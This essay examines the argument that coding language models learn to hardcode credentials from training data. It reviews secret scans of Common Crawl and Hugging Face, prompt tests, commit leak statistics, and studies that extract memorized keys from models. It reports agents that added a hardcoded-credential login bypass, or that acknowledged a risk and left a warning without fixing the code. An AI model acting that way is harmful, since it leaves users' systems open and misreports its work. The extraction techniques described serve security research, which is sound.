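# Dylan Ayrey's argument that language models learn to hardcode credentials from their training data

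## The claim and the credentials found in training data

Hardcoding means writing a password or key directly into a program's source code. The first line of Python below hardcodes a key for Stripe, the payments company, and the second fetches the same key from outside the code.

```python
stripe.api_key = "sk_live_9fK2..."
stripe.api_key = os.environ["STRIPE_API_KEY"]
```

The key is a credential, or secret, a string that lets whoever holds it use a service as its owner would. Both lines work equally well on the programmer's own machine. But anyone who gets a copy of the first, from a public repository on GitHub or the source of a web page, also gets a working key. A copy of the second reveals only the name of an environment variable, a value that the computer stores outside the code and the program reads when it runs. Deleting a hardcoded key afterwards does little to protect it, because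 older versions and other people's copies of the code still contain it. The owner has to revoke the key and issue a new one.

Language models that write code have often hardcoded credentials when they could have avoided it. Dylan Ayrey, a security researcher, argues that they learned to do this from their training data, which is full of code with hardcoded credentials.

Ayrey created TruffleHog, an open-source program that searches files for credentials and then tries each one against the service that issued it. By his account, he and two co-founders, Dustin Decker and Julian Dunning, left their jobs in 2021 to work on it full time. He is chief executive of the company they formed, Truffle Security, which sells secret scanning to businesses and so has an interest in people believing that credentials leak often and that AI makes the leaking worse. His best-known interviewer on the subject,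 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), shares that interest as an investor in the company. *Investing in Truffle Security* (2021) announced that a16z was leading the company's Series A round, and the firm hosted the podcast in which Ayrey made his case in February 2025. A little over eight months later, a16z and Intel Capital jointly led a $25 million round, according to Intel Capital's *Truffle Security Raises $25 Million Series B to Expand NHI Security* (2025).

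### The argument and who made it

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The training corpora of language models, meaning the bodies of text and code from which they learn, contain a great many hardcoded credentials.
2. A model reproduces the patterns that are common in its corpus.
3. Models do in fact recommend hardcoding when a programmer asks for code that needs a credential.
4. So the training data is one cause of the bad advice, and better data would reduce it, or better post-training (the further training that shapes a model's behavior after its first pass over the corpus).

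In the second step, the model imitates the lines in its training data that hardcode credentials, but fills in new or dummy values. Repeating someone's actual key from that data is memorization, which is a separate risk.

Most of the written argument comes from Ayrey's colleague Joe Leon. In *LLMs are Teaching Developers to Hardcode API Keys*, Leon (2024) supplied the third step by asking popular models for code that used Slack and Stripe. His explanation was that millions of open-source repositories contain hardcoded credentials, and that models that train on them "are learning the wrong behavior." He had no measurements of any training corpus at that point. He predicted that hardcoded secrets would become more common and assured readers that TruffleHog would keep detecting them.

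Two months later, in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, Leon (2025) reported a scan of a large public web archive for hardcoded secrets. He concluded more cautiously that exposure to such secrets "likely contributes" to models' advice to hardcode credentials, alongside other datasets, fine-tuning, alignment techniques and the context of the prompt.

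Ayrey made his own contribution in early 2025 on an a16z podcast episode, *What DeepSeek Means for Cybersecurity* (Long, Ayrey and colleagues, 2025), released the day after Leon's second post. According to the firm's summary of his segment, Ayrey thinks many of the problems with AI-written code come from how developers trained the underlying models and carried out their security alignment. The chapter list for the video version, a16z's *Avoiding vulnerabilities in AI code*, starts with how to protect code in the age of generative AI, then covers whether any of the embedded secrets are live, data curation, reinforcement learning and Constitutional AI, a method of training a model against written principles. The summary and chapter list show that Ayrey supported the first and fourth steps of the argument, but the written reasoning that connects them appears only in Leon's version. In 2026 Ayrey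 returned to the first step under his own name, with a much larger scan.

### The Common Crawl scan

Common Crawl is a non-profit organization that regularly publishes free copies of a broad sample of the web, which many developers use to train language models. Leon scanned the December 2024 archive, which holds 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages on 47.5 million hosts, divided into 90,000 files. Twenty servers processed the files from a queue. Each server downloaded a file of about four gigabytes, decompressed it, split it at each record header, ran TruffleHog on the pieces and stored the results.

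He ran TruffleHog in a mode that reports only verified credentials, or live secrets. For each string that looks like a key, the program tries to authenticate with the relevant service and counts the string only if the attempt succeeds. This excludes revoked keys and placeholders such as "your-api-key".

The scan found 11,908 live secrets of 219 types on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. Some press reports, including SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data*, gave the number of pages as 2.76 billion, which is more than the whole archive contains.

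The twelve thousand secrets appear on nearly three million pages because many were copied. Leon found 63% of them on more than one page. A single key for WalkScore, a service that rates how walkable an address is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. He also noticed that some web-development firms put the same key into every client's site. Counting by page, he is right that models see "millions of examples" of code with hardcoded secrets, but a large share of those examples are the same few snippets.

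The most frequently leaked type was the Mailchimp key, with nearly 1,500 different ones in the HTML forms and JavaScript that websites send to visitors' browsers. One page contained seventeen live Slack webhooks, which are addresses that let anyone who has them post to a Slack channel. These are all examples of bad hardcoding, but website front-end code is quite different from the short Python scripts that models write in the third step of the argument.

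The scan also doesn't support Leon's headline. He searched only one archive, from December 2024, and DeepSeek released V3, the base model for its R1 reasoning model, on 26 December 2024, so the crawl almost certainly came too late for V3's main training run. Earlier archives probably hold live keys at a similar rate, since old websites change slowly, and if DeepSeek trained on those, its corpus had the same problem. That inference is reasonable, but Leon did not examine DeepSeek's data.

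Ayrey's count of live credentials understates how many examples of hardcoding a model learns from. He points out that a model in training cannot tell valid keys from invalid ones, so dead or made-up keys teach hardcoding just as well. He reports that strings that resembled secrets but failed verification far outnumbered the live ones, though he gives no count. Verification is the right filter for finding which accounts are in danger, but it discards most of the evidence about what a model learns.

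The company's interest in the subject matters less because somebody else could repeat the work. Common Crawl is public, TruffleHog is open source, and Leon printed the command he ran. The count would now be lower, because he persuaded the vendors whose users were most affected to revoke several thousand of the keys.

### The Hugging Face scan

Hugging Face's website hosts models and datasets, including most of the open data that developers train on. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey describes copying every public dataset on the site, unpacking the various file formats into plain text and running TruffleHog on the result with verification switched on. The data comprised 187 million files and 7.6 petabytes, about nineteen times the size of the Common Crawl scan. It contained 221,303 different live secrets in 6,003 datasets. The scan finished cleanly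 on about 670,000 of roughly 815,000 dataset repositories, so the true number of secrets is probably somewhat higher. *Hugging Face security analysis*, by it4sec, summarizes an earlier talk in which Ayrey reported about 70,000 secrets with a quarter of the site scanned.

A copy of Ayrey's post archived on 1 August 2026 is dated 1 June 2026, but he published it, at least in its present form, in the second half of July. The text refers to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which first became public on 16 July in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Truffle Security's blog index, *The Dig*, also lists the post between the release notes for July and those for August. Ayrey mentions holding the post back until the owners of the most dangerous keys had confirmed his warnings, which may explain the earlier date.

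Fewer than 1% of the datasets contained a live secret, but those that did include some of the most important. The Stack, a collection of GitHub source code for training code models, and its copies contain 51,571 of the live secrets, or 23%. Dolma, the Allen Institute for AI's open corpus, and its variants contain 28,110, or 13%. The two groups overlap because keys from The Stack reappear in Dolma.

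Reuse of that kind explains much of the spread. Someone scrapes GitHub or the web once, other people filter and remix the result, and each new version carries the old keys. Ayrey found 44% of the secrets in more than one dataset and 19,380 in ten or more. Nearly all of those 19,380 had passed through one of the big scraped corpora. The extreme case is a key for Infura, a service that connects programs to the Ethereum blockchain. Someone pasted it once into a ChatGPT conversation. WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, included the conversation, and the key spread from there to 1,131 datasets.

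The Stack is better evidence for the first step of the argument than the web archive, because it consists of the sort of code that programmers ask models to write, and developers have certainly trained on it. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports a later scan of The Stack v3, a snapshot of 224 million public repositories that closed in August 2025. The company tested the candidate credentials in late July 2026, and the 543,699 that still worked had been public for a median of 784 days. Files last changed in 2014 contained 3.72 live credentials per million files. The rate was 9.54 for 2022 and 11.62 for the first seven months of 2025, the highest in the dataset.

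That rise is at best weak evidence for Leon's forecast that hardcoding would spread, because the company counted only the credentials that still worked in July 2026. A key from 2014 had twelve years in which its owner might revoke it or the service might shut down, compared with little more than one year for a key from 2025. The rate would therefore rise toward the present even if programmers had hardcoded credentials equally often throughout.

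Models may not be trained on these particular keys. Hugging Face's *stack-v3-full*, the page for the raw corpus, warns that its files may contain credentials and directs anyone who wants to train a model to a separate edition with personal data redacted. The number of repositories and the file layout that Truffle Security describes suggest that it used the raw version. Redaction protects a key's owner but does less to keep models from learning to hardcode credentials, since a line that assigns a redacted string to `api_key` still shows a model where other people put their keys.

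The makers of the best-known commercial models keep their training data private, and Ayrey acknowledges, "I can't tell you what's in them." Extending the findings from open corpora to those models is an inference, though a fairly safe one given how much all developers depend on public code and the public web. The proportions could still differ a good deal between companies.

Ayrey's 2026 post is mainly about what a thief could do with the keys, and hardly about coding habits. He counts 349 live GitHub tokens, 223 of which allow their holder to change code in repositories, and 8,594 working database logins. Another 11,496 keys belong to AI providers, and he estimates that thieves could run up at least $920,000 a year on the OpenAI and Anthropic keys alone. He advises publishers to scan datasets before releasing them and owners to replace any key that has ever been public, but neither measure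 would change what a model learns about where to put a key. The databases behind the leaked logins were mostly tiny, and many had names like "test" and "myfirstdatabase" or belonged to to-do apps. Ayrey mentions this for a different reason, but it bears on coding habits because these databases come from the tutorials and side projects of people learning to program, which a model would imitate when someone asks it for a short, complete example.

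### The missing ratio

How many hardcoded keys a corpus contains settles less than it seems to. When a model continues the text `stripe.api_key =`, it draws on how often each continuation followed similar text in training. Let *h* be the number of examples that continue with a literal string, and *s* the number that read the key from an environment variable or some other safe place. A model with nothing else to go on, before any post-training, would hardcode at a rate of about

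*h* / (*h* + *s*).

The scans give a lower bound on *h* but no figure for *s*. TruffleHog could not have measured *s*, because a line that reads an environment variable contains no secret to find. Suppose a corpus holds a million hardcoded examples. With a hundred thousand safe examples, the model would hardcode credentials about nine times in ten; with twenty million, it would do so about one time in twenty. TruffleHog would find the same number of secrets in both cases. The figure of one page in a thousand doesn't give the ratio either, because most web pages contain no code that needs a credential.

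The totals make even *h* look more clear-cut than it is, because some keys belong in the code. Google spent more than a decade telling developers that the API keys for products such as Maps were not secrets, and developers followed that guidance by putting them in web pages. Google later let the same keys access its Gemini models. The security newsletter tl;dr sec summarizes a later study in which Leon describes nearly 3,000 Google keys in the November 2025 Common Crawl archive that had gained this access. A model that learned from those pages to put a Maps key in a web page learned a practice that was correct at the time.

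Someone could measure the ratio by checking how each file in The Stack that uses Stripe's Python library sets the key. That is a far smaller job than reading 7.6 petabytes, but neither Leon nor Ayrey reports having done it.

Ayrey has, however, suggested a reason why the ratio might be worse in training data than in the code that people write. According to an AI-written review of *Follow the data to learn the secret*, his March 2026 talk at the BSidesSF security conference, he found that data curation favors hardcoded keys. Curators run code in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and prefer to keep what runs cleanly. A script with a hardcoded key can run as it is, but one that reads the key from an environment variable stops with an error if nobody has set that variable, so it tends to be discarded even though it is the better script. The mechanism is plausible, and if it is strong,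 it would matter more to the argument than a count of leaked keys. The review doesn't give the size of the effect, which must depend on how the sandbox is set up. Without a network connection, neither script would get a response from Stripe, and a curator who supplied dummy values for missing variables would remove much of the bias.

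## Do coding models recommend hardcoded keys?

In December 2024, Leon tested where language models put the key when asked for code. He requested code to send a message to a Slack channel and code to make a one-dollar charge through Stripe, each using the company's Python SDK, a library of ready-made code for developers. He typed the requests into the ordinary chat products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For open-source models, he used Hugging Face's programming interface and left settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is, at their defaults.

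In its documentation, Slack told developers to read the credential from an environment variable, while Stripe told them to put it in the code. A model that followed the documentation would therefore have hardcoded only the Stripe key. Leon found that most models hardcoded credentials even for Slack, and that the latest and most advanced models did best. Stripe's documentation may explain some of the hardcoded Stripe keys, but it can't explain why models also hardcoded Slack credentials.

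The body of his post gives the number of models as nine, but its summary says ten, as does Truffle Security's webinar page for the research, *Are LLMs Teaching Developers to Hardcode API Keys?* A bigger problem is that he reports no repeated trials. Models generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce a hardcoded key on one try and an environment variable on the next. To measure this kind of variation, Flood (2026), in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* for the security consultancy IOActive, ran a set of coding requests five times through each of 20 models at a high temperature. The tests covered many kinds of security flaw. On about a third of them, the score moved by more than five percentage points between runs, and on 13.8% it ranged from perfect to zero.

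The wording of a request also matters. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues describe nine common pitfalls in security research on language models, including sensitivity to small changes in a prompt and vague model names that could refer to several versions. All 72 peer-reviewed papers they examined had at least one of the nine, so such problems are not limited to blog posts like Leon's. His two prompts show that popular models hardcoded credentials in response to ordinary requests in late 2024, but not how often they did it.

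### One model, two answers

Leon also gave both requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o in two parts of the code editor VS Code, using the assistant GitHub Copilot. GPT-4o hardcoded the credentials in the chat window but used environment variables in the edits view, where Copilot writes into the file the programmer has open.

He intercepted the traffic to find out whether Copilot was sending the model different instructions. Each view had its own system prompt, the standing instructions an application sends with the user's message, but neither mentioned security. A content filter called "CodeVulnerability" had flagged the chat answer before he saw it. VS Code labelled the code "Hardcoded Credentials" but still showed it to him, above a small line reading "1 vulnerability". He overlooked that line the first ten times it appeared. Clicking it opened an explanation of why hardcoding is a bad idea.

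The same model gave different answers in the two views. If that difference is real, something besides the training data must also affect where a model puts a key, but with so few attempts it could be chance. Flood later found a similar gap on a much larger set of requests, though for security flaws in general. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% when he called the model directly and 78.7% inside OpenAI's Codex app, without added security instructions.

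### When a placeholder becomes a leak

Neither of Leon's requests included a key, so the models had no real key to put in the code. He must have counted a line with a placeholder where the key would go as hardcoding.

```python
client = WebClient(token="your-slack-token")
```

The line leaks nothing, because the token in it is a dummy. It is reasonable in a lesson on sending Slack messages, since it keeps the example short and an experienced programmer knows to store the token somewhere else. But the quickest way to run the code is to paste the real token over the dummy one. If someone does that and commits the file, the token is saved in the project's version history, and it leaks if the repository is public or later becomes public.

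*VibeGuard* (2026), a proposal for automatic security checks on AI-written code, describes this route, in which the user replaces the placeholder with a real value and never moves that value to an environment variable. Leon was most worried about people with no coding experience, who are least likely to know that a step is missing. They will probably keep whatever the model writes, so it matters a great deal whether the model writes a placeholder or reads an environment variable.

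An environment variable lowers the risk without removing it. The token still has to be stored somewhere, often in a `.env` file in the project folder, and committing that file leaks the token just as hardcoding it would. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities in 200 publicly deployed applications that AI agents had written almost entirely. It traced 72 of the vulnerabilities to a security step that the agent had left to the user, such as keeping secret files out of the repository. These included committed environment files. A test like Leon's would pass the code in such a project, and it would fail many placeholders that never lead to a leak.

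### Leaks in AI-assisted commits

Counting actual leaks avoids this problem. GitGuardian, which like Truffle Security sells secret detection, scans every public commit on GitHub. According to its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), commits that named Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as a co-author leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2% in 2025, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. These percentages appear to be secrets divided by commits (28.65 million over 1.94 billion gives 1.5%), so a commit with five keys would count five times.

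The rate climbed from near zero in January to 31 secrets per thousand commits in August, about 2.4 times the human rate, and then fell to 13 per thousand in December, which GitGuardian describes as effectively the human level. The company connects the fall with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September and suggests that either the model or the way people worked with it had improved. But it also describes a steady decline after a peak in July and August, so the improvement probably began before that model came out.

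The yearly and monthly figures are inconsistent. The yearly average of 3.2%, or 32 per thousand, is higher than the rate in the worst month, which is impossible. Rounding doesn't explain this, because Claude Code commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so the lower rates in the later months should have brought the average well below the August peak. GitGuardian offers no explanation. Its senior developer advocate, Dwayne McDaniel, also contradicted the report in TFiR's interview *AI Code Is Leaking 29M Secrets*, saying that the rate "never crossed back to parity" with the human one. The rate evidently fell in late 2025, but it is uncertain whether it reached the human level.

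Commit size may explain much of the gap. From April onward, Claude Code commits averaged about twice as many lines as human ones, so twice as many secrets per commit means roughly the same number per line. By the end of the year, the differences in length and in leaks had both mostly disappeared.

The comparison also can't show who supplied the key. A model doesn't have the live key to a user's Slack account unless the user types it into the conversation or lets the agent read a file that contains it. When the key turns up in a public commit, the user may have pasted it over a placeholder, asked the agent to include it, or failed to notice that the agent had copied it from a `.env` file. GitGuardian stresses that the developer controls the commit and can override the model's suggestions. Deng and colleagues found a project whose instruction file explicitly told the agent to put an OpenAI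 key in the code, disguised with a simple letter-shifting cipher so that it would supposedly be safe to publish, and the agent did so.

The people behind the two sets of commits may differ as well. McDaniel guesses that programmers who check Claude's work usually sign the commit themselves, while the co-author line tends to appear when someone runs a quick test and lets Claude finish the job. If he is right, the comparison partly measures how careful the users are. The baseline also includes AI-written code, because GitGuardian recognizes AI assistance by a bot account or a co-author line and counts code as human when a person commits it under their own name without that line.

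Leon predicted that hardcoded secrets would become more common as people followed the models' advice. The number of new secrets on public GitHub rose by 34% in 2025, but the number of commits rose by about 43%, so there were slightly fewer secrets per commit than the year before. This gives the prediction little support so far, though it doesn't prove that habits improved, because GitHub now blocks many recognizable keys before they become public.

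### Agents in established projects

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) makes a more closely controlled comparison between pull requests from five coding agents and pull requests from humans. Pull requests are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review and accept. Both sets date from December 2024 to July 2025, and the human ones came from projects where agents were also at work. All the projects had more than 100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity.

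Lines that looked like hardcoded credentials appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones. OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor had the lowest rates, at 0.5% each. Claude Code had the highest, at 3.3%, but that is only about eight of its 241 pull requests. Its pull requests were also unusually long, with a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for humans.

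Kraishan searched for text patterns, which can't distinguish a live key from a dummy value in a test. People may also give agents fewer jobs that involve credentials. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that agents in general hardcode credentials more than programmers do. It doesn't conflict with Leon's result, because Leon's models had to write a script from scratch, whereas an established project usually has a place for its credentials already, and an agent can follow the existing code.

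### Tests of newer models

The later tests show that models still hardcode credentials, but not how often current models do so by default. Flood gave 27 models and coding applications 730 coding requests, none of which mentioned security. He checked 27 of the resulting C programs for hardcoded secrets and found them in 21. Each system answered each request once, so those 27 programs must all be answers to the same request. This result therefore covers an even narrower range of tasks than Leon's, but about three times as many systems. Flood also lists hardcoded credentials among the usual faults in scripts for Jenkins, a tool that builds and deploys software automatically, but gives no separate count. He recommends security reviews, which IOActive sells.

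*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports that hardcoded credentials made up 7.2% of the weaknesses in the Python code that models wrote and 27.8% of those in the Java code. These are shares of all weaknesses, so they would rise if models stopped making other mistakes. The credentials often appeared in code that connects to a database. Ayrey found thousands of working logins in the same kind of code in public training data.

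Newer models have not automatically written more secure code. The longest series of results across model generations comes from Veracode, a company that sells software security testing. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports that the share of programs free of the flaw under test stayed between about 45% and 55% from 2023 onward, while the share with correct syntax rose from about 50% to 95%. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the average security pass rate at 56%.

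Hardcoding may be an exception to that trend. Veracode tests for four other kinds of flaw, and results differ widely between them even though the average is flat. Models do well on flaws that are recognizable in a line or two, such as a badly built database query, and poorly on those that require following data through a program. A hardcoded key is visible on a single line, so it resembles the flaws that models handle well. Leon's finding that the newest models did best and the fall in Claude Code's leak rate are both consistent with hardcoding being an exception, though neither is strong evidence by itself.

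Models can avoid hardcoding credentials when told to. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok Code Fast 1 a series of twelve coding tasks on a login system, along with its credentials. Agents told not to hardcode the credentials rarely did, even when comments in the code argued for convenience. When the researchers instead told agents to hardcode them, while comments in the code warned against it, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 increasingly left the credentials out as the tasks went on. These two models had clearly learned that hardcoding is bad practice. But every version of the experiment included an instruction one way or the other, so it doesn't show what the agents would have done without one, which was Leon's question.

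Deng and colleagues show that an agent can recognize a risk and create it anyway. In one of their applications, the agent had responded to a login error by adding a login bypass with hardcoded credentials. To test whether newer models would repeat such mistakes, they took 70 vulnerabilities of various kinds, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and asked agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models for the same feature again. With a short request of the kind a beginner might write, the mid-level model reintroduced the flaw in 54 of 210 runs, or 25.7%. Across all models and prompts, agents reintroduced the flaw in 434 runs. In 90 of those, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk, often adding a warning or a comment instead of fixing the code.

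Telling the agent that the code should be ready for production cut the rate from 25.7% to 11.0%. Deng and colleagues don't report hardcoded credentials separately, but the drop suggests that agents often treat a short request as a request for a demonstration. A placeholder key is normal in a demonstration, and a beginner who asks for a working app may not know to ask for more.

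## Memorizing a key and imitating a habit

Models write text in tokens, pieces a few characters long, and pick each one according to how likely it is to follow the text so far. After a model writes `stripe.api_key =`, the next token largely decides whether the line is safe. A quotation mark begins a literal string, while `os` begins an environment lookup.

```python
stripe.api_key = "sk_test_Vb7..."
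stripe.api_key = "your-api-key"
stripe.api_key = os.environ["STRIPE_API_KEY"]
```

The model may have memorized the key in the first line from its training data, or invented it by imitating the look of many other keys. A memorized key may open a stranger's account, but an invented one is useless to a thief and amounts to a placeholder, like the string in the second line.

### Repetition and variety

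Suppose again that the corpus contains *h* hardcoded examples and *s* safe ones, and that a particular key appears in *n* of the hardcoded examples. A model that reproduced these frequencies would write that key at a rate of *n* / (*h* + *s*).

A model trained on 600 hardcoded examples and 400 safe ones hardcodes a key six times in ten. If all 600 contain the same key, it writes that key every time it hardcodes. If they contain 600 different keys, each should appear only about once in a thousand answers, and in practice less often, because a model can't store every string it sees once. It learns what the keys have in common, such as the `sk_test_` at the start, and fills in the rest with plausible characters. Stripe test keys in the usual older format have 24 random characters after that prefix, which allows about 10⁴³ combinations, so an invented key will practically never match a real one.

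How often a model hardcodes credentials also depends on its sampling settings. A model that assigns the quotation mark a 60% probability would hardcode on every request if it were set to always choose the most probable token.

*Hubble* (2025) used pairs of language models to test how repetition affects memorization. Both models in a pair trained on the same English text, but one also trained on inserted passages that imitated sensitive data. The models had one or eight billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Memorization depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the whole corpus, so a password that appeared once was less likely to be memorized in a larger corpus. Models could also forget a passage that appeared early in training and was never repeated.

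Adding more text of the same kind therefore dilutes each leaked key. But it increases *h* and *s* in the same proportion, so a larger corpus can protect the owners of leaked keys without weakening the habit of hardcoding.

Leon says that models learn hardcoding from invalid secrets as well as from valid ones. This is true of revoked keys, because nothing in a program's text shows whether Stripe still accepts a key. Placeholders are a little different, because `"your-api-key"` doesn't look like a key and a model can learn when programmers use one or the other. A model trained on a corpus full of placeholders learns to write placeholders rather than key-shaped strings.

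### Do models memorize keys?

Ayrey writes that by the time a key reaches a published corpus, it has been "folded into model weights." Neither he nor Leon tested whether any model would output a key their scans found. The widely copied Infura key appears in 10,162 file locations on Hugging Face, but that count is a poor guide to how often the key appeared in any one model's training data, and so to how likely the model is to have memorized it. No developer trains on all the datasets that contain the key, and many remove duplicates first.

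Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested models directly for memorized keys in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*. They removed credentials from GitHub files and asked code-completion tools to fill the gaps. From 900 prompts, GitHub Copilot produced 2,702 strings that had the right format for a key and passed checks for obvious dummies. Amazon's CodeWhisperer produced 129. The researchers found 200 of Copilot's keys on GitHub, which is good evidence of memorization because an invented key has almost no chance of being there. Two keys still worked, and both came from Stripe's documentation.

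The other 93% of Copilot's keys had no match. Some may have been real keys that their owners had since deleted, but most were probably invented. Even prompts designed to extract memorized keys mostly produced imitations. Some completions read an environment variable instead of hardcoding a key.

Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, studied open models, where they could see the probability of every token. They gave each model up to seven lines of a real file, then the start of the line containing the key, up to the end of the key's fixed prefix (`AIza` for Google). They tested each completed key on the service that would have issued it. If this didn't confirm the key, they searched for it on GitHub and excluded examples from vendors' documentation.

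Token probabilities differed clearly between real and invented keys. When a model reproduced a real Google key, the probabilities were low for roughly the first five tokens and then rose. By the tenth token, they were above 0.9 for all 100 real keys studied. For invented keys, many were scattered between 0 and 0.9 at the same point, and some of these keys fell into loops such as `A2-2-2-2`.

Nie and colleagues used these differences to steer models toward memorized keys, and also blocked characters that the key's format didn't allow. With 1,200 prompts for each of five models, they extracted between 95 and 358 real keys per model. The total was 1,076, counting a key once for each model that produced it. A standard search for the most probable completion, without steering, found 845, and Huang and colleagues' method found 230.

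Many of these keys were not dangerous. The largest group was Stripe test keys, which can't charge a real card. The models produced few real Amazon Web Services keys, probably because they had mostly memorized the example key from Amazon's documentation. But Nie and colleagues also gave each of the five models 100 prompts for the kind of Stripe key that does charge real cards, and extracted 47 in total. Some of those may no longer have worked, because a key only had to match one on GitHub to be counted.

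Their prompts can't measure the habit of hardcoding because each one already contained the start of a key, so the model had no opportunity to write code that read the key from an environment variable.

A model can memorize a random string. In *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 240,000 sequences from Dolma and tested whether OLMo-1B, a small open model trained on Dolma, could reproduce them. It reproduced 847 perfectly, and 102 of those looked like secrets. The researchers identified these by eye, so some could be harmless identifiers. Still, this result comes closest to connecting Truffle Security's scans with a model's output, because Ayrey found thousands of live keys in the Dolma family of datasets.

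Chen and colleagues blame the way models divide text into tokens. The usual method builds its vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together in ordinary text. It splits a key into an uneven mixture of single characters and longer pieces, occasionally including an English word such as "cut". Some pieces are far more common than others, which makes the key more predictable to the model than it looks to a person. As evidence, they report that token-level entropy, a measure of unpredictability, was 8.1 bits for the secrets and 11.2 for other text. Sample size explains at least part of that gap. The 102 secrets contain only 1,047 different tokens, which limits their entropy to about 10 bits, while the comparison text contains 47,945.

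The models in these studies are all old or small. In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended the work to newer commercial systems, whose token probabilities outsiders can't see. They first ran a controlled test, fine-tuning three open models on code that contained 100 planted keys for each of five services. Asking a model directly for its most likely completion recovered an average of 28 to 44 keys per hundred, depending on the model. Training a local model on the answers and searching that model for keys raised the range to between 35 and 49.

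They then tried three deployed models with the same coding prompt. They show three keys from Qwen3-27B, two from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from GPT-Codex 5.3, nearly all of them for DeepSeek's service. All six had matches on GitHub, but a dummy key that many people had copied would also have a match, and the researchers did not test whether the keys worked, for ethical reasons. The local model had also trained on public code, so any key that came from it rather than directly from the commercial model could have been memorized from its own training data. The six keys suggest that recent models can still leak memorized secrets, but don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

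### Does changing the data change the code?

Memorized keys prove that a model can reproduce particular strings from its training data. To show that the model also learned the habit of hardcoding from that data, someone would have to change the training examples and check whether the model's code changed too. Researchers have done this on a modest scale for other faults in code.

*Quality In, Quality Out* (2025), the larger experiment, fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on 4.4 million Python functions, 4.98% of which had at least one quality problem. The model then wrote 551,000 functions, and 5.85% of them had a quality problem, close to the rate in the data. A second copy, fine-tuned on the same collection without the faulty functions, wrote significantly fewer bad ones, and its code worked just as often. This is good evidence that a model picks up bad practice from its fine-tuning data, though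 the study was about code quality in general.

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, came closer to the subject, because hardcoded passwords were among the faults they removed from the training data. They ran a security checker over 113,811 Python functions and trained two copies of a small model, CodeT5, one on the full set and the other without the 6% of functions that the checker flagged. But they tested the copies with only five requests, none of which needed a credential, and most of the answers were too broken to judge. In the one useful comparison, the copy trained on the full set wrote an unsafe database query and the other wrote a safer one. Xia and Alalfi fairly call their results "weak but supporting evidence".

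Both experiments started from models that had already learned to code from unfiltered data, so they show the effects of fine-tuning. Ayrey and Leon's claim is mainly about pretraining, the long first pass over the corpus. Nobody seems to have published a study that varies the share of hardcoded credentials, or of insecure code in general, in a pretraining corpus. *Hubble* varied pretraining data under careful controls, but it studied memorization of English text.

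A large survey of the field, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), nonetheless states that "the foundation of model insecurity lies in pretraining data." Its argument is that public repositories are full of insecure patterns, so models tend to write code that works but isn't secure. That is probably right, since a model has to learn the pattern somewhere, but it leaves open how much of the behavior would remain if the data were better.

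### Other causes

Some alternative explanations, such as vendor documentation, also work through the training data. The public web pages that models train on include Stripe's advice to hardcode the key and the tutorials that copied it. The extraction studies suggest that models learned such pages thoroughly, since the models could reproduce the example keys from Stripe's and Amazon's documentation. This supports the training data as a cause but weakens the suggestion that careless developers are to blame. It also means that removing every leaked key from a corpus would leave some of the most influential examples in place.

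The context of a request also affects the output, partly because of patterns in the training data. Programmers tend to hardcode credentials in tutorials and quick scripts and to use environment variables in mature projects, so the ratio of *h* to *s* depends on the surrounding text. A model that had learned both patterns would hardcode credentials when asked for a short example and avoid doing so in a well-kept project. This would explain why GPT-4o could give different answers in two parts of VS Code, and why agents in established projects hardcoded credentials so rarely.

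If so, better instructions should help where the model has already learned a safe alternative. *Broken by Default* (2026) ran 50 coding requests through five models, with and without a system prompt that asked for secure, production-ready code. With the prompt, the share of vulnerable programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, or ten fewer out of 250. Code for authentication and cryptography improved modestly, while mistakes in memory allocation hardly changed. Instructions may work better against hardcoded credentials than against most flaws, because the agents that Saebo and colleagues told not to hardcode them rarely did.

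A model can copy a key itself from its context, as well as the pattern of hardcoding keys. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found real API secrets in 111 coding conversations with a chatbot, and in 84 of these the user had provided the secret. A working key in AI-written code is therefore weak evidence of memorization unless someone has checked that the key wasn't already in the conversation.

The remaining explanation is that developers select or reward code that runs. The AI-written review of Ayrey's BSidesSF talk describes filtering code this way in a sandbox, but neither it4sec's summary of the talk nor Ayrey's later post on the Hugging Face scan mentions it, so it isn't clear whether or how he measured the effect.

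The effect would depend on how the code reads the key. If the variable is unset, `os.environ["STRIPE_API_KEY"]` stops a Python program immediately. The equally common `os.getenv("STRIPE_API_KEY")` returns `None`, and the program continues until it contacts Stripe, where a script with a dummy key would also fail. A sandbox would therefore penalize `os.environ` more than `os.getenv`.

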